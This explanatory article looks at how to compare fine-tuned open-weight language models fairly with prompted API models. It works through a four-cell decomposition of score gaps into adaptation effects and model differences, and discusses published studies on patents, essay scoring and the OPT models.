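# Comparing fine-tuned and few-shot prompted language models fairly

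## How fine-tuning and few-shot prompting adapt a language model

Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting are two methods of adapting a language model to a particular task, such as sorting legal documents or answering medical questions. Fine-tuning trains the model further on data for the task or the field, which changes its weights. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts a few solved examples in the model's input before the question. Researchers often compare the two methods by fine-tuning a fairly small model that anyone can download and prompting a much larger one that outsiders can only query through its provider. The gap between their scores then reflects the difference between the models as well as the difference between the adaptation methods.

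### Weights, prompts and outputs

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, such as 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the" in the book's example. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the calculation. A neural network does the calculation, and the result depends on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training. Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights.

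A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. Prompting works because the training text contains many questions followed by answers, so answers are probable continuations of questions. Classification can be done the same way. Jurafsky and Martin suggest classifying the sentiment of a film review by ending the input with a phrase such as "the sentiment of this sentence is" and checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token.

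Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, put all this in one line:

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \phi)$$

A language model's output $y$ is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the question $x$, the weights $\theta$, and the text $\phi$ that accompanies the question. This text consists of instructions, solved examples, and the prompt template, which is the fixed wording and layout into which each question goes. Fine-tuning changes $\theta$, and prompting changes $\phi$. A test score therefore reflects both $\theta$ and $\phi$, even for a fine-tuned model, because its test questions also have to be worded in some way. The same weights and prompt can also give different answers on different runs, because the output is sampled, unless the software always takes the most probable token.

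### Methods that change the weights

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a trained model, the base model, and a set of inputs $x$ with their correct outputs $y$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write its aim as

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the correct output and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. In words: compute how probable the model makes each token of the right answer, nudge every weight in the direction that raises that probability, and go through the examples again. The base model need not be fresh from its first training. Developers usually put their models through a round of this same procedure, instruction tuning, on tens or hundreds of thousands of general instructions with good responses, and a researcher who downloads the result fine-tunes it a second time.

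Adjusting every weight takes substantial computing resources and leaves one full-sized model per task. Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, to avoid this. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small correction, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a square matrix 12,288 wide, the width of GPT-3's layers, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with $r = 4$ adjusts 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins. With the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Adding $BA$ to $W_0$ after training lets the adapted model run as fast as the original. *BaLoRA* (2026), which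 builds a Bayesian variant of LoRA, still describes the same frozen weights and merging step.

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but unlike supervised fine-tuning, it needs a way to score answers rather than example answers to copy. In the version that Tiwari and colleagues use, the model generates a group of answers to each question and a program scores them, for instance by checking a mathematical result. The update then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

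Domain-adaptive pretraining continues a model's original training on unlabelled text from one field, before the model is fine-tuned for a particular task. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They took RoBERTa, an older model trained to fill in masked words, and trained it for one pass over 2.68 million biomedical papers, about 7.5 billion tokens. Then they fine-tuned it on labelled examples. On ChemProt, a task about relations between chemicals and proteins, the extra pretraining raised the score from 81.9 to 84.2. To test whether more training of any sort would have helped, they also gave RoBERTa extra pretraining on Amazon reviews. That version scored 79.4, lower than RoBERTa without extra pretraining. A "fine-tuned medical model" may have had both domain-adaptive pretraining and fine-tuning, which change its weights for different reasons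 and with different data.

### Methods that change the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, set the standard terms for prompting. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets an instruction and the question. One-shot prompting adds one solved example, called a "shot" or demonstration. Few-shot prompting adds as many examples as fit in the model's input, which for GPT-3 meant 10 to 100 because its input could hold only 2,048 tokens. Newer models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so input length limits the number of examples less often, but Jurafsky and Martin warn that adding more examples brings diminishing returns.

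Adapting a model through examples in its prompt is usually called in-context learning, although no weights change and the examples' effect ends with the conversation. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one it encountered in training. There is some evidence that examples mainly show the model what the task is and what form the output should take. Jurafsky and Martin infer this from the finding that demonstrations with wrong answers can still improve results.

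Examples are only one part of $\phi$. People also rewrite the instructions by hand. Prompt optimization automates this work with a program that proposes new wordings or new choices of examples, scores them on sample tasks, and keeps the better ones. This search leaves $\theta$ unchanged, but it may use many labelled examples that never appear in the final prompt.

### The same sixteen examples, used twice

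Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, tested fine-tuning and few-shot prompting on the same models with the same number of labelled examples. One of their tasks, RTE, asks whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. For example, the invented pair "Maria sold her bicycle to a neighbour" and "A neighbour bought Maria's bicycle" would be labelled Yes. Suppose a researcher has 16 such pairs, eight labelled Yes and eight No.

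When the pairs are used as training data, the model processes them one batch at a time. Each pair is written as a short text containing the two sentences and a question mark, and the target is the token Yes or No. The model assigns a probability to the correct token, and the training software adjusts the weights to raise it. Mosbach and colleagues repeated this for 40 passes over the data, with a small step size (a learning rate of 0.00001). After training, the researcher no longer needs the 16 examples. The model receives a new pair by itself, in the same layout, and the answer is whichever of Yes and No has the higher probability.

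For few-shot prompting, the researcher puts the 16 pairs into a template with their labels filled in. One template, which Mosbach and colleagues took from the GPT-3 paper, consists of the first sentence, "question:", the second sentence, "Yes or No?" and "answer:". The researcher joins the 16 completed items and adds the new pair at the end without its answer. The model processes the whole text, and the researcher again compares the probabilities of Yes and No. The base model's weights do not change, and the prompt for every further pair includes the same 16 items. In this experiment, 32 RTE examples would already have exceeded the OPT models' input limit, whereas fine-tuning can use any number.

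| | Fine-tuning on the 16 examples | Prompting with the 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | A new set of weights, or a small adapter beside the old ones | The text of the examples, a few kilobytes |
| Paid once | 40 training passes over the examples | Nothing, or one reading of the examples if the software caches it |
| Paid at every query | Processing the new pair | Processing the new pair and all 16 examples, unless cached |

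Whether fine-tuning or prompting takes less computation depends on how many queries the model will answer. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, estimate that $k$ examples in the prompt multiply the computation per query by about $k + 1$, so 17 times here, and that a token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use. On those figures, 40 training passes over 16 examples take as much computation as reading 1,920 examples. Prompting adds 16 readings to every query, so fine-tuning takes less computation overall once the same model has answered more than 120 queries. This estimate is rough. It leaves out trial runs with other settings and assumes that the prompted model processes the examples afresh for each query.

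A model such as GPT-3 does not have to reprocess the examples in its prompt for every query. It processes text from left to right, so the intermediate results for the examples do not depend on the question that follows, and software can store and reuse them. This removes most of prompting's extra computation per query but requires more memory. Liu and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's cache for 32 examples of 512 tokens each would take 144 gigabytes.

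Comparisons of computation can mix the effects of model and method, just as accuracy comparisons do. Liu and colleagues report that their fine-tuned model needs over 1,000 times less computation per query than few-shot GPT-3. By their own formula, a factor of about 40 comes from the method, because fine-tuning removes the 41 examples from the prompt. The remaining factor of about 32 comes from using a different model, which has 11 billion parameters instead of 175 billion and uses only about half of its parameters on each token.

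### Training, validation and test sets

Researchers divide the labelled examples in such a study into three sets. The training set supplies the examples for fine-tuning or for the prompt. Researchers use the validation set, also called the "dev set", to choose the template, the learning rate and which checkpoint saved during training to use. They use the test set only for the final score, because a system chosen for doing well on certain questions will look better on those questions than on new ones.

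The sizes of the training, validation and test sets vary widely between tasks. Among the tasks that Gururangan and colleagues used, one on medical abstracts had 18,040 training, 30,212 validation and 30,135 test items. Another, on partisan news, had 515, 65 and 65, so a single test article changed accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Validation sets are a particular problem for studies of few-shot methods. Someone with only 16 labelled examples doesn't have a thousand more for choosing a prompt, and a study that uses them without saying so relies on more labelled data than its title suggests. The RAFT benchmark, which Liu and colleagues used for one of their tests, prevents this by providing 50 training examples for each task, no validation set and a test set whose labels are not public.

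### Open-weight and API-only models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, train them further, or keep a frozen copy and run it again years later. With an API-only model, outsiders send text to the provider's interface and get text back. The user of an open-weight model therefore controls both $\theta$ and $\phi$, while the user of an API-only model controls $\phi$, or most of it, and can change $\theta$ only where the provider sells fine-tuning, on the provider's terms. Even then, the user may not know what the training consisted of. Mosbach and colleagues left GPT-3 out of their experiments for that reason, although OpenAI offered fine-tuning for it.

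### How large models came to be prompted and small ones fine-tuned

According to Jurafsky and Martin, until 2019 people normally solved language tasks by labelling data and training a classifier on it. From about 2018 that increasingly meant fine-tuning a pretrained model, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Prompting existed, but its results were poor. GPT-3 changed this in 2020. It was ten times larger than any earlier model of its kind, and Brown and colleagues only prompted it and left fine-tuning to future work. They compared its scores with the best published ones, which mostly came from smaller, fine-tuned models. With a few examples in the prompt, it scored 71.2% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, matching or beating fine-tuned models that also had no documents to consult.

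The division of labour that followed was due in large part to hardware and access. Hu and colleagues reported that fully fine-tuning GPT-3 took 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory, and that LoRA reduced this to 350 gigabytes. Outside researchers also lacked the model's weights. Mosbach and colleagues, with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors, could fine-tune models of at most 30 billion parameters. Prompting a very large model through an API required no hardware and no experience of training models.

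Researchers fine-tuned the models they could train and prompted the rest. Mosbach and colleagues found that by 2023, most studies of how well the two methods carry over to unfamiliar data compared a prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned model on the scale of RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million parameters, a five-hundredth as many as GPT-3. In one of those studies, the amount of data also differed, with the fine-tuned models given the full training set and GPT-3 given a handful of examples.

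## What the gap between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one measures

Studies still compare a small fine-tuned model with a large prompted one, as early GPT-3 studies did. In *Fine-Tuned ‘Small’ LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, Bucher and Martini (2024) fine-tuned several small models on tasks such as judging the tone of newspaper articles, and prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus to do the same tasks without examples. The fine-tuned models won on all four tasks, and Bucher and Martini concluded that a larger model is no substitute for task-specific training data. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), a study of models that ask users clarifying questions, compares LoRA-tuned models with seven prompted ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with the stated purpose of quantifying the value of fine-tuning. A gap between two different models cannot measure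 that value by itself, nor can it show which model is better.

### The four cells

Two models and two adaptation methods give four combinations, or cells. In the table below, $O$ is an open-weight model and $A$ is a model behind an API. The subscripts $P$ and $F$ stand for prompting and fine-tuning. The scores are invented percentages of correct answers.

| Invented scores | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
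|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | $O_P = 62$ | $O_F = 86$ |
| API model | $A_P = 82$ | $A_F = 90$ |

The usual study runs only $O_F$ and $A_P$. It reports the difference, $86 - 82 = +4$, as a win for the open model.

$A_F$ is often missing because researchers have no access to it. *LLM4SFC* (2025), which generates programs for industrial controllers, used OpenAI's models through an intermediary that did not offer fine-tuning. Lack of access does not excuse leaving out $O_P$, because anyone who has fine-tuned an open-weight model already has the base model and can prompt it with one more pass over the test set. Some recent studies include $O_P$. *SAGE-QA* (2026), on answering questions from a given passage, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, and also prompted the untuned versions on the same 10,000 questions it used for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

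Sometimes a study fine-tunes the API model but not the open ones. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) sorted Germans' written answers about why they take part in surveys, and fine-tuning raised a GPT model 16 points above its own few-shot result. Comparing the tuned GPT with the study's open models, which were only prompted, would favour the API model, just as the usual design favours the open model by fine-tuning only that one.

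### Splitting the gap

Adding and subtracting $O_P$ splits the reported gap into an adaptation effect and a model difference:

$$O_F - A_P = \underbrace{(O_F - O_P)}_{\text{adaptation effect, open model}} + \underbrace{(O_P - A_P)}_{\text{model difference, both prompted}}$$

With the invented scores, this is $24 - 20 = 4$. Fine-tuning gained the open model 24 points, and it needed 20 of them to make up for being the weaker model. Adding and subtracting $A_F$ works just as well:

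$$O_F - A_P = \underbrace{(A_F - A_P)}_{\text{adaptation effect, API model}} + \underbrace{(O_F - A_F)}_{\text{model difference, both fine-tuned}}$$

Now the sum is $8 - 4 = 4$. The open model leads by 4 points in the headline comparison, but it trails by 20 when both models are prompted and by 4 when both are fine-tuned, so the lead doesn't mean that the open model is better. Nor does it mean that fine-tuning adds 4 points, since it adds 24 to the open model's score and 8 to the other model's.

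The disagreement between the two splits has a simple form. Subtracting one adaptation effect from the other gives the same number as subtracting the corresponding model differences:

$$(O_F - O_P) - (A_F - A_P) = (O_F - A_F) - (O_P - A_P)$$

Both sides equal 16 here. Statisticians call this quantity an interaction. It is zero, and the two orders agree, only if fine-tuning adds the same number of points to both models. Otherwise, each model has its own adaptation effect. Averaging the two orders would give an adaptation effect of 16 and a model difference of −12, but these figures describe neither model.

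Moradi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models*, ran into a similar pattern when they had models write software tests from written requirements. A fine-tuned open model with 8 billion parameters performed about as well as GPT-4.1 models did before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the GPT-4.1 models too, and these had the highest scores overall. With only the usual two cells, the study would have reported a tie. (GPT-4o graded the outputs, so a model from the same developer was judging the GPT-4.1 models.)

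Equal gains would be surprising, partly because scores have a ceiling. A model that starts at 82 can gain only 18 points. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Measured as the share of errors removed, the invented gains look more alike, at 63% for the open model and 44% for the API model. Gains vary widely even among small models. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) tested eight models on extracting merchant details from bank transactions, using two prompts, before and after fine-tuning. The gains in F1 ranged from 0.208 to 0.921. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). It runs from 0 to 1, so the model with the largest gain must have started below 0.08.

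Two studies that filled all four cells differ on whether fine-tuning helps the weaker, open model more. Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026), in *RA-DPO*, trained models to detect sexism in social media posts. Walsh, Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting*, trained models on 148 examples to judge whether a learner's short answer shows understanding of a concept.

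| F1 | Open model, prompted → tuned | API model, prompted → tuned | $O_F - A_P$ | Split through $O_P$ | Split through $A_F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4o | 0.522 → 0.600 | 0.724 → 0.826 | −0.124 | 0.078 − 0.202 | 0.102 − 0.226 |
| Walsh and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini | 0.165 → 0.408 | 0.681 → 0.735 | −0.273 | 0.243 − 0.516 | 0.054 − 0.327 |

Fine-tuning helped the API model more in the sexism study and the open model more in the grading study, but both results are less firm than they look in the table. Wang and colleagues also left Llama untuned and changed only the cut-off at which its probability for "yes" counts as a yes. This raised its score to 0.604, so the whole gain from fine-tuning may amount to a better cut-off. A better cut-off cannot account for all of GPT-4o's gain, because the best one raised the untuned model's score only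 to 0.764.

The choice of measure matters even more in the study by Walsh and colleagues. Fine-tuning raised F1 for both models but slightly lowered accuracy, from 0.812 to 0.789 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.587 to 0.571 for Llama. The untuned Llama had mostly answered "false", which can give passable accuracy but a very low F1. When performance is measured by accuracy, the interaction almost disappears.

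### Four questions a study may be asking

Whether the missing cells matter depends on the study's question. The table lists four common questions, the runs each requires, and the answers for the invented scores.

| Question | Runs required | Answer for the invented scores |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | Both models prompted, or both fine-tuned | The API model, by 20 points prompted and 4 fine-tuned |
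| Which adaptation method is better? | The same model, prompted and fine-tuned | Fine-tuning, by 24 points for the open model and 8 for the API model |
| Which available system should we deploy? | Every system we could really use, adapted as we would adapt it | The tuned open model, unless we can fine-tune the API model |
| What could this model do if well adapted? | Several methods on that model, with a serious search for good settings in each | At least 86 for the open model and at least 90 for the API model |

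We can't say which model is better without specifying how the models will be adapted. Here the API model wins either way, but the order could also reverse between the two columns. The comparison is also weak evidence about any other models. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to recognise posts from an anxiety forum. Its F1 on those posts was 0.812, compared with 0.806 for a prompted GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.846 for a prompted Claude Sonnet 5. If they had tested only one of the two commercial models, their choice would have determined whether the fine-tuned model came out ahead.

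Comparing fine-tuning with prompting as methods requires testing both on the same model. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder before and after training on 8,454 programs. It also reports that fine-tuning narrowed the gap between open and proprietary models to 1.7 points, with the largest Qwen scoring 71.2 and a prompted Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 72.9. That holds for a fine-tuned Qwen and a prompted Claude, but fine-tuning both models would narrow the gap only if Claude gained less than Qwen from the same programs, and nobody trained Claude on them.

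A model's potential is how well it could do if well adapted. Any score it reaches shows that it can do at least that well, but a low score is weak evidence of low potential, because a better prompt or a longer training run might have raised it. Researchers studying potential should therefore put real effort into adapting each model. They don't have to use the same method for all of them, since one model may do best with fine-tuning and another with a carefully searched prompt.

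### The case for comparing unlike systems

For someone choosing a system to deploy, the comparison between $O_F$ and $A_P$ can be the right one, because an organisation deploys a model together with whatever adaptation it can afford and is allowed to do. If the provider does not sell fine-tuning, $A_F$ is not an option and can be left out. Requiring equal treatment could even do harm, because the organisation would have to judge an open model as a prompted system that it never meant to use.

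Meher (2026) argues in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* that political scientists need to know which approach suits their question and resources, rather than which is superior in theory. The models in the study sorted terrorist incidents into nine types of attack. On a sample of 2,000 incidents, three fine-tuned models reached between 72.85% and 79.70% accuracy, while the best prompted commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 65.85%.

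Most of the other considerations Meher raises also favour fine-tuning. Training one of the small models cost $5 to $15 in rented computing. The trained model then classified 37,709 incidents on a consumer laptop in five and a half minutes, whereas Meher estimates that sending about 170,000 incidents through an API would take about 14 hours. Researchers can replicate results with a stored copy of the model, while providers change and withdraw theirs. Descriptions of attacks and victims can also stay at the university.

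Meher prompted the commercial models without examples, so better prompts might have closed the gap. Meher grants that they would probably help, but replies that people use an API to avoid this kind of work, and that weeks spent on prompts could cost as much as fine-tuning. This is a good reply for someone choosing a system to deploy, because the effort is part of the system's cost. But it assumes that the labels already exist. The training set held 170,623 labelled incidents, and the costs would compare quite differently for a researcher who had to pay for labels. Meher recognises this in calling labelled data the real barrier.

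The defence fails when a deployment result is used to support a claim about causes. Meher also writes that fine-tuning "overwhelmingly dominates model scale" in classification. The large commercial models were not fine-tuned, so most of the evidence for that claim changes model size and method together. A comparison within the same study is somewhat better evidence, because at least all the models in it were fine-tuned. In that comparison, a model with 8 billion parameters did worse than two models less than a fortieth of its size.

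A deployment study should also include models that are cheap to run, and its test data should resemble what the system will meet in use. Huynh and Pham did both. MentalBERT, an encoder with 110 million parameters that they also fine-tuned, scored 0.831 and beat their fine-tuned Qwen, a model 27 times its size. They then deleted words such as "anxiety" from the posts, because an early-warning tool is most useful for people who have not yet named their condition. Qwen's score fell from 0.812 to 0.559, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 0.806 to 0.720. Anyone who had chosen Qwen over Luna for its small lead on the original posts would have chosen the worse system for the people it was meant to find.

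### A small Llama against GPT-5 and Claude on patents

*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) compares a LoRA-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with Claude Opus 4.6 and three sizes of GPT-5 on two patent datasets. The first is a private set on data storage and networking, in which each patent belongs to one of five categories, and the second is a public set on vision technology, with 14 categories that can overlap. The paper reports micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all categories before computing F1 and equals accuracy when each item has exactly one category.

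Each commercial model got three kinds of prompt: an instruction alone, an instruction with five examples, and a request to reason briefly before answering. Claude Opus 4.6 with five examples had the best result on both collections.

| Micro-F1 | Storage patents | Vision patents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.860 | 0.785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, five examples | 0.823 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5, five examples | 0.807 | 0.652 |
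| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, best of two prompts | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The fine-tuned Llama leads by 3.7 points on the storage patents and 3.3 on the vision patents. The last row nearly fills the $O_P$ cell, which lets us roughly split each lead into a tuning gain minus a model difference. The tuning gain is about 65 points on the storage patents and the model difference is about 61. On the vision patents, they are about 55 and 51. A prompted Llama scores at chance level on the storage patents, where random guessing among five categories scores 0.20. This may reflect a failure to follow the required answer format as much as a failure to understand the patents.

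The two models are not perfectly matched. The prompted model is the instruction-tuned version, Instruct. Yousefiramandi and Cooney built the headline model from the plain version and attached a small classifier to its internal state after the last token, so it does not produce text. Their study also includes a closer match that gets less attention, a version of Instruct fine-tuned to write its answer as text using the same templates. It scored 0.82 and 0.81. Claude is level with that model on the storage patents and about 6 points behind it on the vision patents.

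Yousefiramandi and Cooney conclude that the best accuracy on such tasks requires supervised training, and that prompting even the strongest commercial models cannot match it. Their evidence is overwhelming for the small Llama. For Claude and GPT-5, it covers only a few prompts, built on templates written for the open models, with five examples, while Llama was trained on 1,481 or 1,731. The study did not fine-tune Claude, so it has no $A_F$ cell. If fine-tuning raised Claude's score by more than 3.7 points on one collection and 3.3 on the other, Claude would beat the fine-tuned Llama on both. Without that run, one can only bound the difference by assuming how much Claude might gain.

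The lead is also small compared with other sources of variation. On the storage patents, it is about 15 of 400 test documents, few enough for sampling error to matter. On the vision patents, three of four training runs with the winning configuration failed to converge, and a separate run of it reached 0.858 instead of 0.785.

The study is more convincing as a deployment study. Both researchers work at Clarivate, which sells patent information, and the storage patents came from the company's own classification work. Clarivate has good reason to ask whether a model on a single graphics card can replace a commercial API. But it should also consider ModernBERT-base, an encoder with 149 million parameters, before choosing Llama. After fine-tuning, ModernBERT-base scored 0.852 and 0.806 and processed more than 80 patents a second, compared with fewer than two for the fine-tuned Llama.

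### An essay-scoring study that prompted its own base model

In *When Rubrics Change*, Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) planned for the $O_P$ cell from the start. They wanted a model that could score school essays on criteria it had not been trained on. Their 500 essays had human scores on six five-level criteria, such as the use of counterarguments. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four criteria, tested it on the other two, and rotated the criteria until each had been used for testing. They also prompted the same Llama without fine-tuning, explicitly to isolate what fine-tuning contributed, and prompted GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 for comparison.

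| | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompted | 0.222 | 0.372 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on other essays | 0.353 | 0.399 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, with test essays' scores on other criteria | 0.431 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.410 | 0.492 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.450 | 0.532 |

Macro-F1 computes F1 for each level and averages the results, so rare levels count as much as common ones. On this measure, the best fine-tuned Llama beats GPT-5-mini by 2.1 points. The extra cell lets a reader split this lead into a gain of 20.9 points from fine-tuning minus a model difference of 18.8. The same fine-tuned Llama scores 1.9 points below GPT-5. These results support the claim by Ashok Kumar and colleagues that fine-tuning, not the choice of model, raised Llama to this level. They do not show that Llama would match a fine-tuned GPT-5-mini, because the study did not train one.

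Fine-tuned Llama's 2.1-point win in macro-F1 depends on the choice of measure and training data. In accuracy, GPT-5-mini is ahead by 2.2 points. Prompted Llama tended to give a few common scores, which hurts macro-F1 far more than accuracy, and fine-tuning corrected much of that. The winning Llama was also trained on human scores for the test essays, though only on other criteria, while the GPT models were not given those scores. When Llama was trained only on other essays, it scored 0.353 and lost to GPT-5-mini by 5.7 points.

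Even the two Llama runs differ in more than their weights. Ashok Kumar and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model to write a short justification before it gives a score. The GPT models also supply a justification, but the researchers asked the prompted Llama for the score alone. Some of the 13.1 points between 0.222 and 0.353 could therefore come from writing the justification. Prompting the untuned Llama for a justification as well would show how much, and would take one more pass over 100 test essays.

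## Comparing the two methods on the same model

Using a single model is the most direct way to remove the difference between models. A researcher takes an open-weight model, fine-tunes one copy, prompts an untouched copy with the same labelled examples, and gives both copies the same test questions. The difference between their scores is the adaptation effect $O_F - O_P$ for that model. Both copies must start from the same checkpoint, because an instruction-tuned model and its base model are different models. The number of examples, tuning effort and prompt quality must also match.

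### Seven sizes of OPT

By 2023, several studies had concluded that fine-tuned models perform worse than prompted ones on test data unlike their training data. The usual explanation was that fine-tuning teaches a model shortcuts that happen to work on the training set. Mosbach and colleagues suspected that the result came from comparing a prompted GPT-3 with much smaller fine-tuned models. They repeated the comparison with seven models from the open-weight OPT family, all trained on the same data as each other and ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters.

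Mosbach and colleagues trained the models on sentence pairs from RTE or a similar dataset, MNLI, then tested them on HANS, a dataset built to catch models that rely on shared words. In an invented example, "The judge thanked the baker" and "The baker thanked the judge" share every word, but the second does not follow from the first. Mosbach and colleagues used 16 examples in the main experiments. They drew ten different sets and tried three prompt templates, because both methods are sensitive to these choices.

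The table shows how far the fine-tuned models were ahead on HANS after training on RTE, in percentage points of average accuracy. A minus sign means that prompting had the higher average accuracy.

| Fine-tuned model | Lead over the prompted model of the same size | Lead over the prompted 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0 | −11 |
| 350M | +1 | −9 |
| 1.3B | +2 | −8 |
| 2.7B | +3 | −8 |
| 6.7B | +12 | +2 |
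| 13B | +11 | +3 |
| 30B | −2 | −2 |

The right-hand column shows the kind of comparison the earlier studies made, between a small fine-tuned model and a much larger prompted one. A fine-tuned model with 350 million parameters scores 1 point higher than a prompted model of its own size but 9 points lower than one 86 times its size, so comparing it only with the larger model makes fine-tuning look weaker. The models trained on MNLI show the same pattern. In Pythia, another family of open-weight models, fine-tuning matched prompting or beat it by up to 8 points at each of the five sizes tested. On new RTE and MNLI questions, which resemble the training examples, the two methods performed about equally well.

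These results are good evidence that fine-tuning has no general weakness on unfamiliar data, but weaker evidence that it is better than prompting. The prompted OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters all had nearly the same average on HANS, which suggests that they had not learned the task at all and that fine-tuning's 12-point lead at 6.7 billion was over a model that was more or less guessing. At 30 billion, where prompting did work, fine-tuning had no lead. A second task, recognising duplicate questions, was too hard for both methods to be very informative, since only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat the score for always giving the more common answer.

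### Which checkpoint to test

Mosbach and colleagues compared three rules for choosing a checkpoint from a fine-tuning run: the one that does best on familiar data, the last one, or the one that does best on HANS. The table above uses the first rule, under which only the largest models did well on HANS. Under the third rule, smaller models did well too, and seven of ten runs of the 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on RTE scored at least as high on HANS as on RTE. The last checkpoint was often good on HANS after training on RTE, but usually poor after training on MNLI. In some runs, accuracy on HANS changed sharply after about 75 training steps.

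The same training runs can therefore support opposite conclusions. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beats prompting on unfamiliar data at 30 billion parameters. The results they selected by HANS score support this, but the table above shows no such lead.

Choosing checkpoints by HANS score also lets fine-tuning use labelled examples of the unfamiliar data, which a prompted model can't use this way because it has no checkpoints to choose from. Mosbach and colleagues concede that using a full evaluation set for this is unrealistic. They found that 50 HANS examples are enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones for a model trained on 128 examples. But 50 labels would still be about three times as many as the 16 training examples in the main experiments. It would be fairer to use the same 50 examples to choose the prompted model's template as well.

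### Eighteen models and an artificial language

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, set three requirements for a fair comparison. First, the task must be new to every model and defined exactly enough to separate familiar data from unfamiliar data. Second, both methods need the same data, and each should run at its best settings. Third, the score must mean the same thing under both methods. Ghosh and colleagues argue that earlier studies have conflicting results because each missed at least one of these requirements.

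To meet the first requirement, they invented six languages. A grammar, which is a set of rewriting rules, generates the strings of each language. There were two grammars, and each was used with digits, Latin letters and tokens that are very rare in training data. In the digit version of one grammar, the symbol A10 turns into "3 1" or "1 2 3", A11 into "6 5" or "6 4 5", and A12 into "8 7" or "9 8 7", each with probability one half. Higher rules control the order of these blocks. A15 turns into A11 A12 A10 or A12 A10 A11, so it can produce "6 5 8 7 3 1" but not "3 1 6 5 8 7". A full string has 15 or 24 blocks. A program can check whether any string is grammatical, and no model can have seen the languages in training. The task also needs no instructions, which different models might interpret differently.

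The experiment covered 18 open-weight models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1 to 1,024 strings for 50 passes. To prompt the models, they put the same strings before the test string, separated by marks such as semicolons. They kept the best pass for fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions of the examples for prompting, and ran everything three times with different training strings. The two methods used the same data but not the same amount of computation. Fine-tuning also had more chances to do well by luck, because they chose its best result from 50 passes and prompting's from only five repetition counts.

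### Why a lower loss may not mean a better grasp of the language

The obvious score for this task is the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds a string $s$:

$$\text{loss}(s) = -\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \log p_\theta(s_i \mid c, s_{<i})$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of tokens in the string and $c$ is the text before it, which is empty for a fine-tuned model and contains the example strings for a prompted one. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the two models' losses are not comparable, because a difference could come from the input, the weights or both.

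Their second argument is stronger. As they added examples, the loss fell on grammatical test strings and also on ungrammatical strings that were nearly right. A model can get better at predicting strings of digits in general without learning which ones the grammar allows.

They therefore proposed a discriminative test. For each language, they made ungrammatical strings by adding, deleting or replacing tokens in grammatical ones, and used a parser to confirm that the results were ungrammatical. The model computes a loss for every string, and the AUC measures how well the losses separate the two groups. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen grammatical string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The main results use strings with a single edit, which are the hardest to detect.

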